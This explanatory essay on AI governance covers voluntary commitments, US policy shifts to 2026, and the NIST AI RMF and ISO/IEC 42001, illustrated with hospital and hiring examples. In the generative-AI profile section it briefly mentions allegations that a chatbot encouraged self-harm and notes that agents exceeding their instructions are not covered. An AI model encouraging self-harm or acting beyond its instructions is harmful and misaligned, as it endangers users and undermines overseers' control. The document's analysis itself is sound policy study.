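*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which companies first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise a campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding rule. Companies can prevent the campaign by cutting just enough pollution in advance that consumers no longer find it worth the time and money.

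A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the companies' side of the calculation. Suppose a proposed law would cost each company 10 and has a 50% chance of passing, while a voluntary programme would cost each 2 and cut that chance to 20%.

- Without the programme: 0.50 × 10 = 5.
- With the programme: 2 + 0.20 × 10 = 4.

Suppose a law would cost each company 10, while a voluntary programme would cost each company 2 and lower the chance of the law by 30 percentage points. Each company would pay up to 3 for that reduction, so adopting the programme saves it 1. If the law had only a 10% chance to begin with, its expected cost would be 1, and no company would spend 2 even to rule it out completely. A government that promises never to regulate therefore removes one of the main reasons to volunteer.

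Maxwell and colleagues also found behaviour that fits the model. US companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, since a campaign for stricter law would be easiest to start there. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested the other half of the mechanism in experiments, where fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek tougher regulation. These results concern pollution, and people may react differently to AI, whose harms are harder to see and count.

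The saving depends on other companies taking part. Suppose the industry has ten identical companies, and each one that joins lowers the chance of the law by three percentage points. If nine have joined, the chance is 23%, and the tenth company faces an expected cost of 2.3 if it stays out and 4 if it joins. If none have joined, a company faces 5 if it stays out and 6.7 if it joins alone. Staying out is cheaper in both cases, so all ten may stay out and face an expected cost of 5 each, when they would face only 4 if they all joined. Economists call this free-riding, because each company hopes to benefit from the lower chance of regulation while the others pay for it.

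A company has more reason to join if politicians will drop the bill only when the whole industry has signed up. The tenth company then decides the outcome for everyone, and joining costs it 4 instead of 5. The experiments suggest that real audiences also respond to full participation, since the programmes weakened demand for regulation most when every company in the industry had joined. Advanced AI suits this arrangement because few companies build the most capable models and it is easy to notice when one hasn't joined. Eight more companies joined the White House commitments within two months of the first seven.

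### Ethics washing

Critics accuse a company of "ethics washing" when it advertises good conduct to improve its image or keep regulators away, while changing little. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made the charge in 2019 against the group's guidelines. He wrote in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that he had helped draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit, and that industry members had insisted on removing the phrase.

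The 2023 White House commitments drew similar complaints. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, observes that the companies already tested their models before release and had not specified what the promised tests would involve or who would run them. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the signatories may already have been following most of the commitments. James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, told O'Brien and Miller that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" after such pledges.

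A public promise to continue an existing practice has some value, because the company will find it more awkward to stop when a rival is about to release a better model. But the promise does not reduce harm when the company signs it, and a politician who mistakes it for new protection may see less need for a law.

The usual reply to the charge is that motives matter less than results. A job applicant is no worse off if her prospective employer tested its software out of fear of regulation. That is true, but the programme may also have prevented a stronger law. Suppose the law in the earlier example would prevent 80 wrongful rejections a year. Without the voluntary programme, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so it would prevent 40 on average. With the programme, that chance is 20%. If the programme prevents 20 rejections whenever the law fails to pass, the average is 0.20 × 80 + 0.80 ×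 20 = 32, and applicants lose. If it prevents 40, the average is 48, and they gain. The break-even point is 30, so a voluntary programme can be much weaker than the law it displaces and still leave people better off.

Maxwell and colleagues are fairly optimistic on this point, because they found conditions under which companies and consumers both gain, partly by not having to pay for a political fight. But their model assumes that consumers know what the companies have done and can start a campaign if it is too little. US factories have to report their toxic releases to the government, whereas outsiders have no comparable count of the errors an AI system makes, so they may abandon a campaign in return for a programme that achieves almost nothing.

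### How US aims changed from 2023 to 2026

O'Brien and Miller reported that the Biden administration presented the 2023 commitments as a quick measure while it worked towards legislation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the second group of signatories listed the commitments among other efforts, including work to protect the public from "harm and discrimination". Biden's October 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI combined support for innovation and competition with measures on privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption. Congress passed no general AI law, and NIST lists the order as rescinded on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office.

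That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", as CIO Dive reported. The institute's standards and testing agreements were voluntary, so it had no power to limit anyone. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, argued that the focus had moved from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the same core mission under a new name. CAISI kept the work on dangerous capabilities, which fits MacKenzie's reading, but Carvao better describes the administration's priorities, as the Action Plan made clear a month later.

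The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The stated reason was free speech. The administration wanted developers to build AI with freedom of expression in mind, without interference from government policy, and agencies to buy AI that reflects truth instead of "social engineering agendas". The free speech argument is easiest to follow for misinformation, because a company that follows official advice on false content may suppress lawful opinions. It is much harder to see how the argument applies to climate change.

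The revision will probably affect the framework's advice on workforce diversity, which has its own category under the govern function. The material on fairness is more secure, because the 2020 Act still requires the framework to contain common definitions of fairness and bias, and the White House cannot repeal a statute with a policy plan.

By 2026 the administration was declining to write binding federal rules and opposing some state ones. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But New York and California had passed laws on the most advanced models, so companies still had some reason to fear regulation.

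Concerns about cybersecurity led the federal government to consider those models again. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had received calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Tech Policy Press notes that the May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing, so the calls may have narrowed the order but did not turn a binding scheme into a voluntary one.

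The order Trump signed on 2 June set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order aims to protect computer systems and national security, and does nothing for job applicants wrongly rejected by a CV-screening tool.

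The administration also abandoned the open process NIST had used to draft its framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration reviewed the new scheme with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other large companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish the details. Smaller AI companies objected, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Developers outside the chosen group cannot prepare for tests they have not seen, and the public cannot judge whether participating companies have agreed to anything demanding.

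## What does the NIST framework ask an organisation to do?

The NIST framework, unlike the 2026 testing scheme for advanced models, is public and free to download. Its first part covers the nature of AI risk and the qualities of a trustworthy system. The second part, the core, consists mainly of 72 short statements that should be true of an organisation that manages AI risk well. A typical one is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". NIST leaves each organisation to work out how to make the statements true.

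### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- **Valid and reliable:** there is evidence that the system does the job the organisation wants it for, and it goes on doing that job over time.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it keeps out intruders, and it withstands attacks and unexpected events or recovers from them.
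- **Accountable and transparent:** people who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for its results.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can find out how the system reached a result and what the result means for them.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** it protects people's anonymity and their control over information about themselves.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** the organisation has dealt with harmful bias and discrimination, and has also considered, for example, whether disabled people can use the system.

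Validity and reliability are the base for the other six, since a system that doesn't work is not trustworthy, however private or secure it is. Transparency also affects all the others, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a system is accurate or fair if the company keeps it secret. Defendants whom courts scored with COMPAS had this problem.

An organisation usually has to trade off some of the seven characteristics of trustworthiness against others. Suppose a hospital removes details from patient records to protect privacy. If it has few records for some group of patients, the model may then predict less accurately for that group, and perhaps be less fair as a result. A complicated model may also predict better than a simple one that doctors can follow. The hospital can measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the simple model, but it can't measure whether the loss is worth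 accepting. NIST says that the answer depends on the values at stake, and asks organisations to make the choice openly and be able to justify it. It also warns that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest characteristic, so a hospital cannot make up for an unfair system by making it very secure.

### How the core and the Playbook fit together

NIST divides the core into four functions, the functions into 19 categories, and the categories into the 72 statements, called subcategories. Map 1, for instance, is the category for understanding a system's context, and Map 1.5 is its subcategory on risk tolerance. NIST does not prescribe a set of forms, so the last column below lists the documents an organisation would most naturally write.

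| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | Likely documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set rules and responsibilities for the whole organisation | 6 | 19 | AI policy, inventory of systems, chart of responsibilities |
| Map | Understand one system, its setting and the people it may affect | 5 | 18 | Statement of purpose, risk tolerance, list of possible impacts |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 4 | 22 | Test plan, results, list of risks not measured |
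| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks and keep watching them | 4 | 13 | Decision to deploy or not, response plan, incident log |

According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's actions are not a checklist and do not necessarily follow a set order. Most organisations would start with Govern, then move to Map, and they should return to earlier functions as they learn more.

The core is terse, and most of the practical advice is in a companion called the Playbook. For each subcategory, the Playbook gives a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and further reading. NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of these suggestions as they like.

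Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that ranks patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse. Like the model that Obermeyer and his colleagues studied, the vendor's model predicts what each patient will cost next year. The hospital works through the framework in good faith, but nobody on its staff has heard of that study.

### Govern

Under Govern, the hospital lists the AI systems it already uses (Govern 1.6) and writes down who is responsible for managing their risks (2.1). Its executives take responsibility for decisions to deploy AI (2.3). Since it is buying the tool, it also needs a policy on risks from outside suppliers (6.1) and a plan for what staff will do if a supplier's high-risk system fails (6.2).

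None of this would reveal that the tool uses cost as a stand-in for need, because the hospital has not yet examined the tool, but it could make the discovery more likely. If the hospital's purchasing rules require vendors to state what their models predict, the vendor will have to say in its bid that the tool predicts cost. Someone at the hospital would have to think of that rule, though, because the subcategory on suppliers mentions intellectual property and other rights but not what a model predicts.

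NIST also wants people with varied backgrounds and expertise to inform these decisions (3.1), so the hospital's choice of team matters. A nurse who runs the extra-care programme may know patients who are very ill but rarely see a doctor, and she might object to ranking people by their bills, which a team from finance and IT might not question.

Govern would have been more useful against a failure like Robodebt, where lawyers had already identified the problem.

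### Map

The hospital now writes down the tool's purpose, which is to find the patients who most need extra care (Map 1.1), and decides how much risk it will tolerate (1.5). It works out how staff will oversee the rankings (3.5) and estimates how likely and how large each good or bad effect would be (5.1). It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

Map 2.3 comes closest to addressing the hospital's error. This subcategory covers whether the data and tests are scientifically sound, and its list of considerations ends with "construct validation". A construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as a patient's need for care. To validate it, the hospital would gather evidence that what the model predicts is a good substitute for that need. Someone who reads only the core could easily miss those two words or not know what they mean.

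The Playbook is much clearer. Its suggested actions for Map 2.3, reproduced on the compliance website myctrl.tools, include documenting "constructs and proxy targets". A proxy target is the measurable thing that a model predicts in place of the construct. The examples of unobservable concepts include "hireability" and "criminality". If the hospital followed this suggestion, its records would list need as the construct and next year's cost as the proxy. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of the Map actions by the US privacy group EPIC, also includes verifying that the project follows the organisation's policies on construct validity.

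Even then, the hospital might see nothing wrong with using cost as a proxy for illness, because sick people generally cost more to treat than healthy ones. Somebody still has to ask whether some patients cost less than others who are equally ill.

The hospital could also learn of the problem from past uses of similar systems and public incident reports, which NIST suggests drawing on for Map 5.1. A hospital that searched these today would soon find Obermeyer's study, which had not been published in 2018. The framework is therefore better at helping an organisation avoid a known failure than at helping it discover a new one.

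### Measure

For Measure, the hospital chooses ways to test the most serious risks and records any risks that it cannot or will not measure (Measure 1.1). It tests the tool in conditions like those in the hospital (2.3), shows that the tool is valid and reliable (2.5), and evaluates fairness and bias (2.11). People who did not build the tool help with the assessment (1.3).

How accurate the tool appears depends on what the hospital compares its scores with. NIST borrows an international definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". If the hospital accepts actual cost as the true value, the tool will appear accurate because it predicts cost well. NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the Playbook, warns that "highly accurate and optimized systems can cause harm", but the warning does not specify which comparison the hospital should make.

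A fairness test might not help either. Obermeyer's data allow at least three comparisons, and the hospital could reasonably choose any of them for Measure 2.11:

- **Predicted cost against actual cost, by race.** The model correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients, so it passes.
- **Black patients' share of those put forward against their share of all patients.** They made up 18% of the patients whom the hospital put forward automatically and about 12% of all the patients in the study. The tool appears, if anything, to favour them.
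- **Chronic conditions among Black and white patients with the same score.** At the cut-off, Black patients had 26% more, which exposes the error.

The second comparison is especially misleading because a busy hospital might well try it first. Black patients in the study were sicker on average, so a tool that ranked people by illness would have put forward far more of them. The hospital would choose the third comparison only if someone already suspected that a score might not reflect how ill the patient was, or if the work on Map 2.3 had raised that possibility.

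After launch, the hospital reviews whether its measures are still appropriate (1.2). The NIST Playbook suggests checking whether measurements taken in one setting hold in another. That would have been useful to hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model, but it would not help here, because the same mistake about cost can occur in every hospital. Affected people should also be able to report problems and appeal (3.3), but a patient who is never offered extra care probably doesn't know that the hospital scored her, so she wouldn't know to do either.

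### Manage

The hospital must now decide whether the tool achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it (Manage 1.1). It ranks the risks it has found and mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts those it considers most serious (1.3). It records the residual risks (1.4), makes sure someone can switch the tool off (2.4), and sets up monitoring that lets staff override a score (4.1).

One question in NIST's *Manage*, another Playbook chapter, addresses the error directly by inviting the organisation to document how far its metrics are consistent with the system's goals. The hospital's goal is to help the patients in greatest need, but its metric is accuracy in predicting cost. An employee in a hurry could still write that the two are consistent because sick patients cost more, and perhaps no outsider would read the answer.

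The hospital might also discover the error without first suspecting the cost measure. Manage 2.1 includes considering "viable non-AI alternative systems", and an obvious one is a list of the patients with the most chronic conditions. If staff compared that list with the tool's ranking, they would notice very ill patients whom the tool had ranked low, and they could look into what those patients had in common. This is probably the best chance the framework gives a hospital with no measurement expert to find the error, although NIST does not require the comparison.

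Doctors' decisions could provide a similar clue. NIST suggests that it may be worth collecting data on how often and why people overrule AI systems. If doctors kept adding patients with low scores to the programme, the hospital would have reason to investigate.

Once the hospital knew about the error, it could respond fairly easily by asking the vendor for a model that predicts health as well as cost. A hospital with a curious team would have several chances to find the error. Another hospital could work through all 72 subcategories just as honestly, never ask the question that would reveal it, and buy the tool with extensive documentation to support its decision.

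### Profiles

The core has to suit film recommenders as well as hospitals, so NIST expects people to adapt it, and it calls an adapted version a profile. A use-case profile applies the framework to one purpose, such as hiring, which is one of NIST's examples. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share. An organisation can also write a current profile of how it manages AI risk and a target profile of how it would like to, then plan how to close the gaps. A profile for patient-ranking tools could turn the two words in Map 2.3 into a specific instruction to compare scores with illness separately for each group of patients.

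The Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024 is the best-known example. It is cross-sectoral, and it covers systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST first describes the risks that such systems create or make worse, and then suggests actions for each function. The twelve risks are:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities: help with making such weapons.
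2. Confabulation: false statements that a system presents with confidence, often called hallucinations.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks or misuse of personal information.
5. Environmental impacts, mainly from the energy that large models consume.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: unequal treatment of groups, or outputs that are all too alike.
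7. Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much or becoming emotionally attached to it.
8. Information integrity: misinformation and disinformation on a large scale.
9. Information security: help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected work.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, such as fake sexual images of real people.
12. Value chain and component integration: faults in data, models or software from other suppliers.

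The list covers much of what the state attorneys general later alleged against OpenAI, including encouragement of self-harm, which suggests that these dangers were foreseeable by mid-2024. No item is specifically about AI agents that exceed their instructions.

Each suggested action has a code that ties it to a subcategory. For instance, myctrl.tools' *Map 2* lists MP-2.1-001, the first action under Map 2.1, which covers ways to determine where data and content came from. The actions do not cover all twelve risks equally. The text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* explains that the working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. A company worried about its energy use would therefore find less help than one that wants to label AI-made images.

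NIST has also begun work on a profile for critical infrastructure, releasing a concept note on 7 April 2026. NIST says the profile will point infrastructure operators towards specific practices to consider when they use AI. If NIST follows the same sequence as it did for the framework, it will next publish drafts and invite public comments.

### What NIST left out on purpose

The framework contains no risk tolerances, pass marks or compulsory tests, and nobody outside the organisation has to check the results. Under Measure 2.6, an organisation demonstrates that its system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5. Measure 2.11 is weaker, since the organisation only has to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A hospital that found a large racial gap and documented it would have met this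 subcategory. Manage 1.3 then calls for a response to the risks that the hospital considers high priority, but accepting a risk counts as a response. Under Measure 1.3, the assessors can be independent or the organisation's own experts, provided that those experts were not front-line developers of the system.

NIST explains that acceptable risk depends heavily on the setting and the use. Because NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, the framework offers a catalogue of outcomes instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements". The objection is that a company can set its own risk limit wherever its product already passes, and customers or patients have no way of knowing. US accident investigators made a similar complaint about the voluntary safety reports of self-driving car companies.

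NIST's reason is convincing for the core, which has to cover every kind of use, but much less so for profiles. When a profile covers a single use, such as hiring, its writers know the setting and could propose a limit, or at least a test that everyone should run. NIST concedes part of the objection, saying that using the framework will not by itself create accountability or the right incentives, and that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle how much risk is tolerable.

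Others have tried to fill some of these gaps. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for developers of large general-purpose models. It identifies nine steps as minimum expectations for anyone who uses the profile, including setting thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks and having testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It also lists independent auditing among the controls a developer should use where appropriate. The profile is firmer than NIST's core, but adoption is voluntary and each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

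A minimum accuracy requirement from NIST would not have protected the hospital on its own, because the tool could have met it by predicting cost well. A compulsory comparison of the tool's scores with patients' illness would have exposed the error. An outside check by people with access to patient records might have too, which is how Obermeyer's team found it.

### The state of the revision

Version 1.0, from January 2023, is still current in December 2026. In August 2026, the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still carried the notice that a revision was in progress. NIST's main topic page on AI, last updated on 30 September, still links to the framework and to the concept note on critical infrastructure.

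NIST has not published an "AI RMF 2.0", although several websites have announced one. The next version may not have that number. Under NIST's numbering rules, the first digit changes only after a major revision, and a minor one would produce version 1.1. If NIST does little more than delete the references that the White House objected to, 1.1 seems more likely. NIST had separately planned a formal review, with outside input, by 2028.

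The delay also affects the Playbook, which NIST intended to update about twice a year. NIST now says the next update will come after the revised framework. Many references in the Manage chapter date from 2022 or earlier, before most hospitals had any experience with chatbots.

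## What does ISO/IEC 42001 certification require and show?

ISO/IEC 42001 suits organisations that want an outsider to review their work, which the NIST framework does not require. Its requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, and many of them produce written records that an auditor can ask to see. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published the same text as a national standard, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

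### Plan, do, check, act

ISO/IEC 42001 is based on Plan-Do-Check-Act, a cycle that manufacturers had used for decades to improve quality. An organisation plans its work, carries out the plan, checks the results, corrects what went wrong and starts again. ISO's standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) have the same clause structure, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its procedures to cover AI.

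Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning. A supermarket chain that wants a certificate covering its CV-scoring software, for example, must first work out its own role (it uses the software but did not build it), whom the software affects, and which parts of the business the management system will cover. It must also decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, a subject the White House has told NIST to remove from its framework. Senior managers have to issue an AI policy, provide the money and staff, and assign responsibilities.

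The chain then sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. In its risk assessment, it looks for anything that could help or hinder its own AI objectives, which might leave out harm to wrongly rejected applicants. Two other requirements make this omission less likely. The chain has to estimate how each risk could affect individuals and society as well as itself. It also has to carry out an impact assessment of how the tool's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people, and consider the results in its risk assessment. It doesn't have to publish either assessment. Finally, it plans how to treat the risks, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

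Under clause 8, the chain carries out this plan. It repeats the assessments at set intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Under clause 9, it monitors the results, runs impartial internal audits and reports the findings to senior managers, who decide what to improve. If it finds that it has not met a requirement, it must, under clause 10, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, find out whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and check that the correction worked.

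If Robodebt's managers had followed such a procedure, an early tribunal ruling against income averaging should have led them to search for other unlawful debts. But officials who left a legal problem out of a cabinet proposal might have left it out of an audit report too.

### Guidance on risk and impact

The clauses give little guidance on method, which ISO and IEC cover in separate guides. ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, covers risk management. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is the identical European edition.

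ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, covers impact assessments. ISO's published contents list (2025) shows the main steps. An organisation decides when to assess a system, who will do it and who must approve the result. It sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. It then describes the system's purpose, data, model and setting, and identifies the people affected. It also records the likely benefits and harms and what it will do about them. Under the heading for unintended uses, the supermarket might ask whether store managers will start using CV scores to decide promotions.

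Both documents are guidance, so the supermarket can earn its certificate without opening either of them.

### Controls and the statement of applicability

A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a test or a piece of software. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine headings, including data, impact assessment and suppliers. Most are a sentence long. Control A.7.4, for example, requires an organisation to set requirements for the quality of its data and make sure the data meet them, but the organisation decides what those requirements are.

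An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It decides which controls its risks call for, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and adds its own where necessary. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. An acceptable reason for excluding a control can be that the risk assessment found it unnecessary. Annex B offers advice on every control, which an organisation can ignore without explaining why.

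Suppose a bank uses the same CV tool as the supermarket. The vendor's tests show that the tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants with a career break 6 percentage points more often than other qualified applicants. The two employers, with figures invented for this example, respond differently:

| | Bank | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable gap (clause 6.1.1) | 2 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
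| Testing the tool (A.6.2.4) | Included: tests pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break | Excluded: the vendor tests the tool |
| Checking the supplier (A.10.3) | Demands new test results after every update | Sends a questionnaire once a year |
| Reports of harm (A.8.3) | Puts a link in every rejection letter | Lists an email address on its website |

Both employers could be certified, even though they set different limits on wrongful rejections. For every 1,000 qualified applicants with a career break, the supermarket accepts 60 more wrongful rejections than there would be if the tool treated them like everyone else. The bank has to reduce that number to 20 or fewer, perhaps by having recruiters reread some rejected CVs.

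An auditor could still challenge the supermarket for leaving the gap untreated if the supermarket had judged it unacceptable in its own risk assessment. The gap might also break discrimination law, and the standard requires a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But an auditor could not fail the supermarket merely for choosing 10 points instead of 2, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum gap.

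### From application to certificate

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. An organisation seeking certification hires a certification body to audit it and proposes a scope for the certificate. Scopes vary widely. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer who uses another AWS AI service needs to check whether the current certificate covers it. BSI, a British certification body, has certified the Saudi standards organisation, which uses AI to help validate data in its laboratories.

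The certification body selects a team and works out how many days the audit needs. Before the audit, it asks the client which records, such as source code or raw data, the auditors can't see. If the team can't do an adequate audit without those records, the audit can't go ahead until the client and the certification body agree on access. Otherwise, the client may earn a certificate without showing the auditors its source code.

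The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents, including the scope, the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability, to judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether people follow those documents, usually on site but sometimes partly by video. They might ask to see the CV tool's impact assessment, then ask a recruiter to show how she overrules a score. They work from samples, so they can miss problems.

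The auditors record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity. A missing signature on one document would probably be minor, and the client can usually resolve it by submitting an acceptable correction plan. If the supermarket had never done an impact assessment, that would probably be major, and the certification body would have to verify the correction before issuing a certificate. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final certification decision.

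ISO (2025) requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A buyer can ask the supplier for that version to see which controls the supplier excluded. The supplier can refuse, though, because it only has to make its controls available to outsiders "as appropriate".

The certification body returns each year for a shorter surveillance audit and carries out a fuller audit before the three-year certificate expires. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the client stops meeting the requirements. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings.

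### Who checks the auditors?

Companies pay the certification bodies that audit them, which gives those bodies a reason to be lenient. Accreditation is meant to counter this. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, assesses whether a certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Since 1 January 2026, an international organisation called Global ACI has managed the arrangement under which they recognise each other's work, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.

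Some certifiers also sell certification without being accredited. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first company Canada accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, warns that no independent body has checked these certifiers' competence (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). BSI (2025) feared a "wild west" of unchecked providers and noted that many of the firms selling AI assurance in Britain also develop AI. Both companies sell accredited audits and gain if buyers avoid unaccredited certifiers, but the concern is reasonable. Buyers can protect themselves by asking for an accredited certificate, and Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) offers a model clause for contracts and regulations.

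Certification bodies already had to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for auditing AI management systems. Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. A certification body can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI or risk, perform their internal audits, or outsource the certification work.

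These rules should prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but a year of AI experience is not much for judging a complicated model. Until the end of 2027, a team leader may also count three information security audits in place of three AI audits. The first certificates were issued before ISO published the rules; AWS obtained its certificate eight months earlier.

ISO's annual survey does not yet show how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces the totals for 16 management system standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. ISO/IEC 27001, its counterpart for information security, had 96,709 certificates.

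### Comparison with the NIST framework

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 225 Swiss francs | Free |
| Other costs | Staff time, plus audit fees for those who want a certificate | Staff time |
| Outside check | Accredited certification, with annual visits | None required |
| Detail | Seven requirement clauses and 38 controls, with guidance on each control | 72 subcategories, with Playbook suggestions and profiles |
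| Limits on error or harm | The organisation sets them | The organisation sets them |

The 225 francs that the IEC charges covers only ISO/IEC 42001. The guide to risk management costs another 155 francs from IEC (2023), and the guide to impact assessment costs 181 from ISO (2025). The total of 561 francs is small for a bank, which will spend far more on staff time and audits. The price matters more to outsiders. A rejected job applicant can read the whole NIST framework for free, but would have to pay to find out exactly what the employer's certificate required.

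ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to verify, but the NIST documents sometimes give better practical advice. NIST's Playbook suggests documenting proxy targets, which could have alerted the hospital to the flaw in its patient-ranking tool. Annex B's advice on validation covers testing methods, the choice of test data and acceptable error rates, but includes no similar suggestion. The impact assessment might still have helped the hospital find the problem, because Annex B lists access to healthcare among the effects on society to consider.

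Dhiman recommends setting up the ISO/IEC 42001 management system first, then using NIST's four functions to manage risk within it. ISO/IEC 42001 allows this because an organisation can choose its own risk management process.

### What a certificate shows about a model

An accredited certificate is good evidence that, at the time of the audit, an organisation had assigned responsibility for the AI systems within the certificate's scope, assessed their risks and set up a way to correct mistakes. An auditor would probably have caught the missing safety plan at Uber's self-driving unit, though not necessarily the one-second braking delay.

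The certificate is much weaker evidence about any particular model. Auditors would normally check that the company had chosen test criteria and applied them, without rerunning the tests. A company whose software misclassified a third of darker-skinned women could in principle pass if it had documented the error, judged it acceptable and met its other obligations. The company could also replace the model a week after the audit, though it would have to reassess the risks. The auditors might not look at the new model until the following year, and then only if it was in their sample.

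For this reason, ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A vendor that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified model" misdescribes its certificate. The certificate also does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act, for which the EU plans separate harmonised standards.

Canada's standards council has tried to connect the two kinds of evidence. Before ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, the council ran a pilot that assessed an organisation's management system against a draft of the standard and separately reviewed individual AI products and services. Sartoretto reports that the council found the standard "intentionally general" and concluded that higher-risk uses also need sector schemes with testable criteria, like those used in food safety. A scheme for hiring software could set the largest acceptable gap in wrongful rejections,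 so the bank and the supermarket would no longer set their own.

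## How do the standards handle fairness, safety and accountability?

The bank and the supermarket set different limits on the same measure, the gap in wrongful rejections. They could also have chosen different measures, and a tool that looks fair on one can look unfair on another. ISO/IEC 42001 lists fairness, safety and accountability among the objectives an organisation might adopt. But neither ISO nor NIST decides which fairness measure should take priority when two conflict, or how much danger is acceptable. Their advice on accountability is more definite, though most of the resulting records stay inside the organisation.

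### Three kinds of bias

Schwartz and colleagues divide AI bias into systemic, statistical and human bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage some groups. US health care had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so a model that predicted costs repeated the pattern. Statistical bias consistently skews results in one direction, whereas random errors balance out on average. A face analysis program that learned from too few pictures of darker-skinned women probably has this problem. Human bias comes from the way people think, including how they fill in missing information. In NIST's example, which appears in Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues*, a person's neighbourhood influences whether the authorities suspect them.

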